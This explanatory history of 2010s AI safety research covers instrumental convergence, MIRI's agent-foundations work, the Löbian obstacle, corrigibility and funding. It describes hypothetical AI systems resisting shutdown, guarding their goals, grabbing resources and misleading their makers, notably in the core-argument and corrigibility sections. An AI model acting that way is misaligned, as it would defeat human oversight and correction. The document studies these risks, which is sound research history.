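# Attitudes toward AI safety in the 2010s: how the research community grew, argued and presented itself to the public

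## How the AI safety community formed and grew

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence. In the 2010s, people mostly used the term for work on future systems far more capable than any that then existed, though it can also cover simpler failures, such as a car misreading a road sign or a chatbot insulting its users. Their central worry was existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. They worried that this risk would come from a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field. Much of their research was on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

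In 2010 a small group of people worked on AI safety, most of them outside the AI profession. By 2019 the field had centres at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley, teams inside leading AI laboratories, and the support of a very large foundation. This growth brought disagreement. Some members held that safe AI would need a mathematical theory of its own, while others wanted to work within machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from data instead of following rules a programmer has written. Many AI researchers thought the community's fears were premature or simply mistaken. Scholars of AI ethics, who study the harms of systems already in use, such as bias and surveillance, objected that these fears drew attention away from people whom AI was already hurting.

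### The core argument

The worry starts from the claim that machines may come to far exceed human intelligence. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known reason in 1965. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a still better one, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need make, but only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Burden, 2023, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). This was speculation, and not everyone who accepted it was afraid. The inventor Ray Kurzweil looked forward to the event and dated it to 2045. The argument for worry requires only that machines at some point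 far exceed human intelligence, even without an explosion, though the speed matters a good deal for whether anyone would have time to correct a mistake.

The next claim is that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, named this the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), after the perpendicular axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't determine its position on the other. By intelligence he means something like skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any end, including counting grains of sand or making as many paperclips as possible. There are minor exceptions, since a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not remain intelligent.

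An obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is morally right and want to do it. Bostrom replies that a system could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. He doesn't have to deny that moral facts exist, or that they would move anyone who fully understood them. The reply works partly because he uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense, which also limits what it establishes. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and leaves open which of them engineers are likely to build. Bostrom does add that a machine that cares only about the digits of pi would probably be easier to make than one that values human welfare, but this is a separate claim about engineering, and the paper offers little argument for it.

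The remaining claim is that most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and to avoid shutdown. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made an early case for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, unless their designers took specific steps to counteract these tendencies. Bostrom restated the idea as "instrumental convergence". For example, a machine built to make paperclips can't make any while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to guard its goal, because replacing that goal would lead to fewer paperclips. And it has a reason to acquire energy, matter and computing power, because these help with nearly any goal.

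Modest goals may not avoid this problem. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can still use extra resources to keep checking the count, as long as it has no better use for those resources.

Together, the three claims imply that a superintelligence with a carelessly chosen goal could destroy humanity without malice. It could have reason to do so because people might switch it off and are made of matter it could use. Good behaviour beforehand would be weak evidence of safety, because such a system would cooperate only as long as cooperation served its goal.

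Bostrom hedges the conclusion in several places. If a system lacks the technology to acquire resources easily, the effort of getting more may outweigh the benefit, and the paper does not resolve how rivals with similar powers would affect the reasoning. Burden questions the more basic assumption that an advanced AI is an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that assigns a score to every outcome and always takes the action with the highest average score, weighted by probability. Humans do not obviously behave like that, so human-level intelligence cannot require it. Whether a superintelligence would have to behave that way is an open question. The argument also gives no date or probability, so people who accepted every step could still disagree completely about what to do in 2010.

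### The organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. Futurists used "Singularity" to mean a point at which technological change becomes incomprehensibly fast, and the founders intended to bring it about. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, the institute's stated mission until 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for advanced AI designed from the start to have humane values. Over the following years the institute turned from trying to build such an AI to trying to prevent the disaster a badly designed one might cause. Burden finds it unclear exactly when this happened, and notes that Yudkowsky regards most of his writing from before 2002 as obsolete. In early 2013 the institute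 sold the "Singularity" brand and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Its main research in the 2010s was agent foundations, the mathematics of how an idealised reasoning agent should decide, learn and modify itself.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, with existential risk prominent among them. The institute gave the subject a base at a famous university until it closed in 2024.

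LessWrong opened in 2009 as a website for people who wanted to reason better. It grew out of essays that Yudkowsky had written for Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006. LessWrong's readers became known as the rationalist community, and they regularly discussed AI risk. Many people who later joined the field came from this community or from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good.

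*Timeline of AI safety* describes the whole period up to 2012 as close to transhumanism, the movement for enhancing humans through technology, and names the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders. Both men also invested in DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010 to build general AI, a system able to learn more or less any task that people can. From the beginning, some of the people funding warnings about advanced AI were therefore also funding its development. Legg himself had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and took its dangers seriously.

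The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge followed in 2012, though *Timeline of AI safety* places its launch in 2013. Tallinn founded it with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees to study technological threats to human survival, including engineered diseases as well as AI. Rees helped found it even though he had put Kurzweil and other prophets of the singularity on or beyond "the visionary fringe" in *Our Final Century* (2003).

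In the same year, a result in image recognition changed the AI profession. A neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto won ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling photographs. It got about 15 per cent of the test images wrong, compared with about 26 per cent for the best rival system. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, and the strengths of the connections between them adjust as it sees examples. The idea was decades old, but faster hardware now let researchers train networks with many layers, which is why the method is called deep learning. Within a few years, deep learning programs had matched human players at most of a set of Atari video games and beaten a world champion at Go.

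The rise of deep learning mattered to the safety community because it changed who counted as an expert on AI. Before 2012, the field was divided among approaches based on logic, probability and search, and only a minority of researchers worked on neural networks. No group could say with much authority what advanced AI would look like, so a philosopher or a self-taught theorist could reason about ideal agents in general without seeming to ignore the state of the art. After 2012, authority passed to the people who could train large networks. In 2013 Google hired Geoffrey Hinton and Facebook hired Yann LeCun, both pioneers of deep learning, and Google bought DeepMind the following year. How seriously a warning about AI was taken now depended largely on whether people like these endorsed it, and few of those giving the warning had trained a network of any size. Deep learning also helped safety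 research because, as Burden observes, it gave researchers a clearer picture of what advanced AI might be, and so made experiments possible where there had been almost only theory.

The organisations founded over the next few years had much closer ties to professional AI researchers. The physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and three colleagues founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. In 2015, some months after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had brought the subject to a wide public, FLI organised an open letter on AI and distributed research grants from a $10 million gift by Elon Musk. Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. In 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, opened the Center for Human-Compatible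 AI at Berkeley to turn AI research towards provably beneficial systems.

Also in 2016, Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, made AI safety one of its priorities. *Timeline of AI safety* lists 2017 grants of $30 million to OpenAI, a laboratory that was itself trying to build advanced AI, and $3.75 million to MIRI. The difference suggests how far the centre of the field had shifted.

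### The names of the field

The field changed its name twice as it moved towards the AI profession. Yudkowsky coined "Friendly AI", which was used mainly at an institute with "Singularity" in its name. Newcomers tended to think "friendly" meant pleasant in manner, but Yudkowsky meant that the system's goals would be good for humanity. The other term in use, "machine ethics", had academic standing, but it suggested teaching moral rules to robots, which is only one possible approach to the problem.

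*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) states that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, coined "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" and its short form "AI Safety" in 2010. (The second author's name is a joke about Microsoft's software.) The paper allows that someone may have used the phrase informally before, and it cites a 1995 journal article on "safe AI". It claims only that Yampolskiy's was the first peer-reviewed use, as far as he knows, and that he made the name popular.

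The word "safety" led outsiders to associate the subject with aviation and computer security, where planning for failure is ordinary professional prudence and doesn't require belief in a singularity. Yampolskiy drew on this similarity, listing failures of real AI systems since 1959 and borrowing methods from cybersecurity. By 2016, according to him, most leading researchers in the field accepted the name, and a subject once regarded as "either science fiction or pseudoscience" was becoming mainstream. But the name also covered the work of an engineer who tests the brakes of self-driving cars, so people could no longer tell from it alone whether a speaker was worried about extinction.

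The term "alignment" was narrower than "AI safety". *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a discussion on LessWrong, traces it to the phrase "the value alignment problem" in an essay that Russell published in November 2014. A contributor with ties to MIRI recalls, in *When was the term AI alignment coined*, that Russell had already suggested the word to the institute that year. MIRI dropped "value" because learning what people value is only part of the problem, and because "value alignment" can sound as if humans and machines both had values to reconcile. The institute's first paper with "alignment" in its title also dates from 2014. The term came into general use later, with a newsletter that the researcher Rohin Shah renamed or launched under that heading in April 2018 and with the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, that July.

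These histories rely largely on insiders' memories, and none of them measures how outsiders reacted. Still, the last of these names has a clear appeal. It describes the technical problem of getting a system to do what its makers intend, which a machine learning researcher could work on without holding any view about superintelligence.

### Staff and money

Estimates of the field's size are rough, especially for the start of the decade. The earliest usable spending figure is for 2014. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an article from the effective altruism movement, puts it at $1.75 million, almost all of it spent at FHI and MIRI. Both were already established and MIRI had been growing, so the total for 2010 was very probably lower. The later figures in the table are estimates by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within effective altruism, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord,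 as reported in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*.

| Year | Estimated spending | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | the same |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | the same |
| 2017 | $10.5 million (forecast) | the same |
| 2019 | about $40 million | 80,000 Hours, in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |
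| 2020 | $10–50 million | Ord, in the same |

The rows of the table measure different things. The figures up to 2017 cover organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from superintelligence, and are meant to count money in the year the work took place. They leave out research on software verification or control that computer scientists did for other reasons, some of which may have been just as useful. The 2019 figure covers only spending by effective altruists and relies on Open Philanthropy's grants database, where large multi-year grants make annual totals fluctuate. For example, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington began in 2019 with $55 million from the foundation to last five years. Ord's range is consistent with either no growth after 2017 or almost fivefold growth. Even so, on any reading of the table, spending was several times higher at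 the end of the decade than in 2014.

Spending figures also overstate how much the amount of work grew. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* assumes that a researcher at a company cost about $300,000 a year, and estimates that one who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI would count for roughly ten times as much in the totals as before. Several leading researchers moved from MIRI and FHI to DeepMind and OpenAI in this period, and each move raised the total without adding to the number of people working on the problem.

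Headcounts depend even more on definition. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker wrote in 2016 that about 100 people worldwide were fully engaged in the work, and that only about a dozen had formal training in relevant subjects such as computer science, mathematics or ethics. The 100 is one per cent of the paper's figure for all AI scientists, 10,000, and both are round numbers. The funding article gives figures by organisation for the end of the same year. It lists seven research fellows at MIRI, the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers at DeepMind, most of whom had only just arrived, and perhaps one each at OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, for a total of about a dozen people in the main technical groups. The two estimates are compatible if the larger one includes philosophers, strategists, organisers and academics with small grants.

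Guesses at the number of full-time technical researchers in 2020 and 2021 range from about 50 to just under 100. They suggest four- to eightfold growth from the dozen researchers in the main technical groups. This fits the spending figures better than Yampolskiy's figure of a hundred for 2016, which would imply that the field had not grown.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to AI safety and security work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. This single funder's 2026 total would be about 25 times what 80,000 Hours estimated that all effective altruists spent on AI safety in 2019, although some of the money will pay for work in later years.

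## The view that safe AI needed its own mathematical theory

### Karnofsky's critique

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong, explaining why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend the institute. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell for its opinion. He understood the institute to be arguing that someone might build a superintelligence with a carelessly chosen goal within 20 to 100 years. The institute concluded that someone first had to work out a theory of "Friendliness", so that the machine's utility function, the formula by which it scores outcomes, would favour what people value.

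Karnofsky thought that reducing existential risk was a promising cause, but he expected a machine designed on this plan to be extraordinarily dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and qualified people had checked the theory and found no flaw, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. He thought the formula might fail to express what its designers meant, or might express it perfectly and turn out to be terrible. The machine might also have a mistaken picture of the world and change a great deal before the mistake came to light. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, who had pointed out that cryptographers still publish faulty proofs of security after decades of practice. Karnofsky argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback and that this one allowed no trial run.

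Karnofsky proposed building tools instead of agents. Google Maps scores many possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. In his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it along with its likely consequences. A tool has no goal that it could advance by deceiving its user. Nearly all software can run this way, so he expected that advanced AI could too, and that people could use it to study the safety of agents before building any. He thought the institute was encouraging the more dangerous design by assuming that advanced AI must be an agent. In response to the worry that someone would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals, he argued that such a person would already be ignoring ordinary caution and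 would be unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness.

He also doubted that the theory would ever matter, because specialised programs might change the world so much before general AI arrived that earlier theory would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet. He thought there was an over 90 per cent chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant.

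The rest of the critique was about the organisation. Karnofsky found its arguments vague and its endorsements unimpressive. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to support this. They spent most of their time on blog posts and rationality training instead of theory. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to set their money aside for other organisations.

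### The replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft and agreed with much of what Karnofsky wrote about the institute's past competence. He reported that two former employees had stolen the money, that the institute had won judgments against both and recovered several thousand dollars, and that at least three staff members now checked the accounts. He explained that a research team would need a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem, and that the institute had concentrated on outreach because it hoped to find both that way. He admitted that the institute's arguments were often unclear.

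He did not accept that its work was dangerous or pointless. He thought Friendly AI might well be too hard, but that failing to try would be worse. The case rested on machines eventually doing most tasks and not necessarily doing what people liked, and it did not require an intelligence explosion.

In reply to the argument about tools, Yudkowsky wrote that "show the user a plan" sounds safe in English, but a programmer has to turn it into something exact. A program that picks whichever explanation will make the user's beliefs most accurate is already choosing its words for their effect on someone's mind. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a man asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program answers that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the program instead scores answers by how well things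 turn out for the user, it may give him false answers that benefit him.

Yudkowsky argued that human approval would help only when people could follow the reasoning. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only with a tree of billions of possible continuations. He also denied that most software acts only with human approval, since cars adjust their own fuel mixture and trading programs buy shares without it. He concluded that a team building a safe tool would need largely the same expertise as a team building a safe agent, but conceded that a tool that never modified itself would remove one part of the problem.

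In the comments, Karnofsky replied that ordinary developers had often made complicated software understandable to its users. Yudkowsky thought that Google Maps was too simple to be a guide. The winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, had blended 107 algorithms, and it was already much harder to say why it made a given prediction.

Muehlhauser added that competition would push teams toward agents, because agents are more useful than tools. Even if the first six teams to build advanced AI were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh might not be. Later events partly supported both sides. The language models of the early 2020s mostly answered questions, and they became very capable without acting on their own, much as Karnofsky had expected. Their makers then turned them into agents, which by 2026 were carrying out long tasks alone or in teams.

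### The turn to mathematics

In early 2013, the year after the critique, the institute changed its name and its work. It had already passed its rationality training to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and Singularity University had acquired its annual conference. *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* announced that the institute would do "one thing: research", and that the research would be mainly mathematical. It left outreach largely to the institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, whose universities had a prestige it couldn't match.

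MIRI divided the problems of Friendly AI into philosophical ones, which nobody yet knew how to state clearly, and mathematical ones, which could be stated clearly enough for an outsider to start work on them. It hoped to turn the philosophical problems into mathematical ones over time, as Claude Shannon had done when he made the vague idea of information into a quantity. Mathematics also had a practical advantage over strategy, because a mathematician can become interested in a well-defined problem without caring whether it matters to the world. A paper on strategy draws on several disciplines, and its readers must accept disputed assumptions about AI. For example, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, read and commented on a draft mathematical result within hours of MIRI posting it online.

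MIRI had not ruled out building the AI itself, and Yudkowsky usually spoke as if MIRI or a group very like it would do so. MIRI's 2013 bylaws, a compromise between him and Muehlhauser, listed among its purposes research, public awareness, advice and, "as necessary", the creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane and stable goals. This affected what kind of theory seemed worth having, because a theory for MIRI's own future project would not have to fit the methods that other AI researchers were using.

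The argument for theory started from self-improvement. If an AI rewrites itself many times, its programmers can test only the early versions, while the later ones will have the power to do lasting harm. The programmers therefore need to know which features of the design will survive every rewrite. Good behaviour in tests on a weak system would not show this, and Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in 2015, later gave two reasons why. The quantity a system maximises may correlate with what its makers want while the system is weak, then diverge from it once the system is strong. A capable system may also have a reason to mislead its makers, as Bostrom's reasoning also implies.

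Soares also thought that safety would be hard to add at the end. He compared the danger to a small decision made in the early 1970s, when the programming language C was designed to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length. Decades later this was still a major source of security holes. Answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2015, Soares said he would prefer advanced AI in ten years, built on a decade of theory, to advanced AI in twenty years, built from nineteen years of hacks and one year of patches. He saw this as a real choice because he expected a better theory of reasoning to also speed up AI.

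Nobody then had a satisfactory theory even for ideal machines. The best candidate was AIXI, a mathematical definition of a perfectly intelligent agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which assumes unlimited computing power. AIXI maximises a reward signal, so it would try to seize control of the signal. It also treats itself as separate from the world it acts on, so it might drop an anvil on its own head, in Yudkowsky's example. Soares said that even with unlimited computing power he would not know how to write a program that reliably pursued a simple goal such as making as much diamond as possible. As far as he knew, nobody outside MIRI, which had three researchers, was working towards a theory that would explain how to do this.

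One questioner asked how MIRI could make its work relevant to future developers without feedback from real systems. Soares joked that someone might have asked Andrey Kolmogorov the same thing while he was working out the foundations of probability, and that Kolmogorov could not have estimated his chances until he had finished. The comparison relies on a theory that succeeded and doesn't account for how many similar attempts failed.

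### The first year

MIRI tried out its plan by holding workshops. At a week-long workshop in November 2012, four people produced a new result about probability and logic, which encouraged MIRI to hold five more workshops in 2013. Thirty-five researchers took part, according to Muehlhauser in MIRI's *2013 in Review*. Fifteen had a PhD, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science. Only three held a university post as assistant professor or above, and almost all were under 30. Muehlhauser judged that MIRI had published about as much progress on Friendly AI that year as in the previous twelve years combined. MIRI had published little technical work before 2013, so the earlier total was easy to match.

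MIRI found two people it expected to hire through the workshops, but they led to less independent work by others than Muehlhauser had hoped. Perhaps the most common complaint from the leading researchers he wanted as collaborators was that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to follow without more effort than they were willing to make. This was awkward for MIRI because it relied mainly on crisp problems to interest academics. As an example of the complaint, Muehlhauser cited a recorded conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who, with Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, debated strategy with MIRI's leaders that October.

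Muehlhauser also found that for every open problem Yudkowsky had described, someone had already published related work. He took this to mean that MIRI could present its research in terms academics would accept, and MIRI therefore wanted problems that outsiders could work on for their own sake. But he thought people made more useful progress when they had Friendly AI in mind, because someone aiming only to publish in a mathematics journal could spend all day on a closely related question of no use for safety.

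### The Löbian obstacle

In June 2013, for example, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published a draft paper about an agent that builds a slightly better agent, which builds a better one still, and so on, like tiles repeating across a floor. They asked how the first agent could be sure that its descendants would be safe. Soares explained their mathematics for LessWrong readers in *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*.

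Suppose the agent reasons in a formal theory T, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof that is at least strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. It acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe. "Safe" here means that the action either achieves the agent's goal or changes nothing that matters. The agent is considering whether to build a successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule. By reading the successor's code, it can prove the following:

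*If the successor takes an action, T proves that the action is safe.*

Before it can approve the successor, it has to prove something slightly different:

*If the successor takes an action, the action is safe.*

To close the gap between them, the agent needs a general guarantee that whatever T proves is true, and T cannot supply one. The agent can't check the successor's proofs one by one instead, because a successor worth building will find actions and proofs that the agent has not foreseen.

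The reason is a theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let φ be any sentence, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. So T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for sentences it can already prove.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L states that if T proves L, then φ is true, or in symbols L ↔ (□L → φ). Any theory as strong as T can express such a sentence. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. It can then derive each of these lines:

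1. □L → □(□L → φ), because T proves that L implies □L → φ, and T can reason about combining its own proofs.
2. □L → (□□L → □φ), by the same kind of step.
3. □L → □□L, because whenever T proves something, it can also prove that it has done so.
4. □L → □φ, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □L → φ, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. L, because line 5 is exactly what L states.
7. □L, because T has now proved L.
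8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

A theory that proved □φ → φ for every sentence φ would therefore prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. An agent using it could prove that any action was safe. When φ is 0 = 1, the argument yields Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

The agent could instead build a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T+1 be T with the added assumption that whatever T proves is true, let T+2 add the same assumption about T+1, and so on. An agent that uses T+2 can approve a successor that uses T+1, which can approve one that uses T. But each generation is one level lower than the last, so an agent that starts at T+100 can have only a hundred generations of descendants before they reach T. Even starting at an infinite level wouldn't help, because by definition any strictly descending series of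 these levels ends after finitely many steps.

Descendants built under this scheme for self-improvement would also become steadily worse at mathematics. In one mathematical game, for example, a player cuts heads off a hydra that keeps growing new ones. Standard arithmetic can prove that the player must win for any particular height of hydra, but it can't prove that this holds for all heights. The theory one level up can prove the general result.

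Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to avoid the descent, each with a strange side effect. One uses an endless series of theories, each of which assumes that whatever the next theory proves is true, provided a certain condition holds. Each theory can check the condition for any given step but can't prove it for all steps at once. This keeps the series consistent, but the first theory also proves that standard set theory contains a contradiction, which hardly any mathematician believes. The other makes an agent's trust depend on an unknown number that falls by one with each generation. An outside observer can see that the number may be as large as one likes, but the agent can't. Soares called such results technical victories and did not think a real agent should reason in either way.

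The problem attracted outsiders, as MIRI had hoped. Nik Weaver, a mathematician who had visited one of the workshops, soon responded with *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). He replaced truth with what he called assertibility, which lets a theory verify its own soundness in a limited sense. He noted that building a successor is harder than approving a single action, because the first agent has to vouch in advance for every judgement the second might make. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) showed that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for the same reason when an agent can reason about itself, and proposed two that remain consistent.

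A more serious doubt was whether real AI would rely on proofs at all. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, pointed out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that recent successes had come from a shift away from logic towards statistical learning. He argued that a proof about the outside world must start from assumptions about how likely different observations are and how reliable the agent's memory is. These assumptions are arbitrary, so the proof is no more trustworthy than a statistical estimate.

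If he is right, the obstacle may come from demanding certainty where an agent can have only probability. Stuart Armstrong of FHI observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would keep their properties from one generation to the next. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

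### From corrigibility to secrecy

In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser reported hearing that some AI researchers had begun to ask what the technical agenda was and what their students could do to help. He had also found that newcomers struggled to contribute at the workshops without better tutorials and more time. Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out the agenda in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, which divided the problem into designing an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, choosing good goals for it, and making it tolerant of its designers' mistakes. MIRI found that the design of reliable agents had the most problems ready for work, and these became the core of agent foundations.

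The best-known idea about tolerating mistakes was corrigibility, which Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong introduced in a 2014 paper. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off. They studied an agent with a shutdown button and two utility functions, one for normal work and one that rewards shutting down once someone has pressed the button. The agent has a reason to stop people from pressing the button if it expects a higher score from normal work, and a reason to get the button pressed if it expects a higher score from shutting down. Adding a bonus that makes the two scores equal removes both reasons, but it also leaves the agent with no reason to keep the button working or to give one to its successors. None of the paper's proposals met all the requirements it set. The idea still spread further than most of MIRI's mathematics, and Russell's centre at Berkeley published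 work on it.

MIRI's most admired result was logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016 for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or disproved. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, but a real reasoner has to work them out. Before doing the calculation, it might sensibly give a 10 per cent chance to the claim that some very distant digit of pi is a 7. Logical induction treats such probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs trade bets on mathematical statements. The prices count as reasonable if no trader that can lose only a limited amount can make unlimited profit. The algorithm is far too slow to use, but in theory reasoners of this sort learn to predict many mathematical facts long before they can prove them. In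 a probabilistic sense they also come to trust their own future beliefs, which is close to what the Löbian obstacle rules out for proofs.

In 2018 Garrabrant and Abram Demski gathered the remaining problems in "Embedded Agency", which MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced. Standard theories describe an agent as if it were a person playing a video game, with a clear boundary between player and game. A real agent is part of the world, smaller than the world it has to model, and made of parts that it could alter or break. The Löbian obstacle and AIXI's anvil were now both examples of this general difficulty. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) described research on embedded world-models as the study of how to model a large physical environment with no sharp line between the agent and everything else.

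MIRI was meanwhile putting much of its effort into projects begun in 2017 that depended on writing software as well as proving theorems. It wanted to find a basis for AI other than gradient descent, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors, and to make it transparent from the start. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) described the purpose of its research as "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a subject without running into nonsense, and announced that it would keep most new results private by default. MIRI feared that a clearer understanding of intelligence might help others build dangerous AI sooner, and it wanted its staff to think without stopping to ask whether each idea was safe to publish. The decision followed from MIRI's beliefs, but it meant giving up much of the academic interest that had been a main reason for choosing mathematics in 2013.

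### Outside reviews

Open Philanthropy carried out the most thorough outside assessment of agent foundations in 2016, when it was deciding how much to give MIRI. Karnofsky, now its executive director, took part in the decision. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months, preferring work by newer staff. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided up the four written papers, with two advisers reading each paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed the papers. Daniel Dewey, who was responsible for the foundation's work on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

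Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The foundation compared the work as a whole to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015 alone. One exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about software that reasons about its own proofs. Its external reviewer thought few computer scientists could have produced the result. The advisers generally did not believe that solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial for safety. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

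The review has some weaknesses as a test. MIRI considered the fifth result, logical induction, more impressive than its older work, but only Dewey and Christiano assessed it because it was still unpublished and confidential. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would have too little time to discuss the work with its researchers. That may be true, but it would make almost any unfavourable review uninformative. Christiano's opinion is a better reason for caution, since he had thought about these questions for longest and was the most optimistic of the advisers.

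Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. To support the fastest growth, it would have given $1.5 million a year for two years. The grant was partly meant to reward MIRI for describing the alignment problem early and in detail, and Open Philanthropy also valued having some people in the field who thought differently. But it complained that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid of being associated with it.

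Dewey explained his own doubts at greater length in 2017. He agreed that theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory, and that people would have good reason to worry about any advanced AI whose reasoning they couldn't describe. But he doubted that MIRI's kind of description would fit the systems people were likely to build. He could find no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict or fix a fault in a real one, and he thought it telling that few AI researchers supported the work. He acknowledged that they might have failed to understand it, as he thought most philosophers had failed to appreciate MIRI's work on decision theory, but the reviewers in 2016 had generally described the papers accurately.

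Dewey thought another approach, based on Christiano's work, was more promising. Developers could train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. It wouldn't need a perfect grasp of human values, because even a rough one would be enough for it to ask before doing anything drastic. Dewey gave about a 20 per cent chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help to align the first advanced AI systems, if people did little other alignment research. Allowing for the other research, he put the chance at 10 per cent. He thought this was enough to justify keeping MIRI's programme at roughly its existing size, since hardly anyone else would fund it.

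Soares replied that MIRI wanted basic concepts that would help developers understand what they were doing, as the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes had done in other areas. It did not expect to prove an AI safe or to remove every bug. He argued that any system that reasons about the physical world has to handle logical uncertainty, so developers who understood this uncertainty would be better able to direct the system at the right problems.

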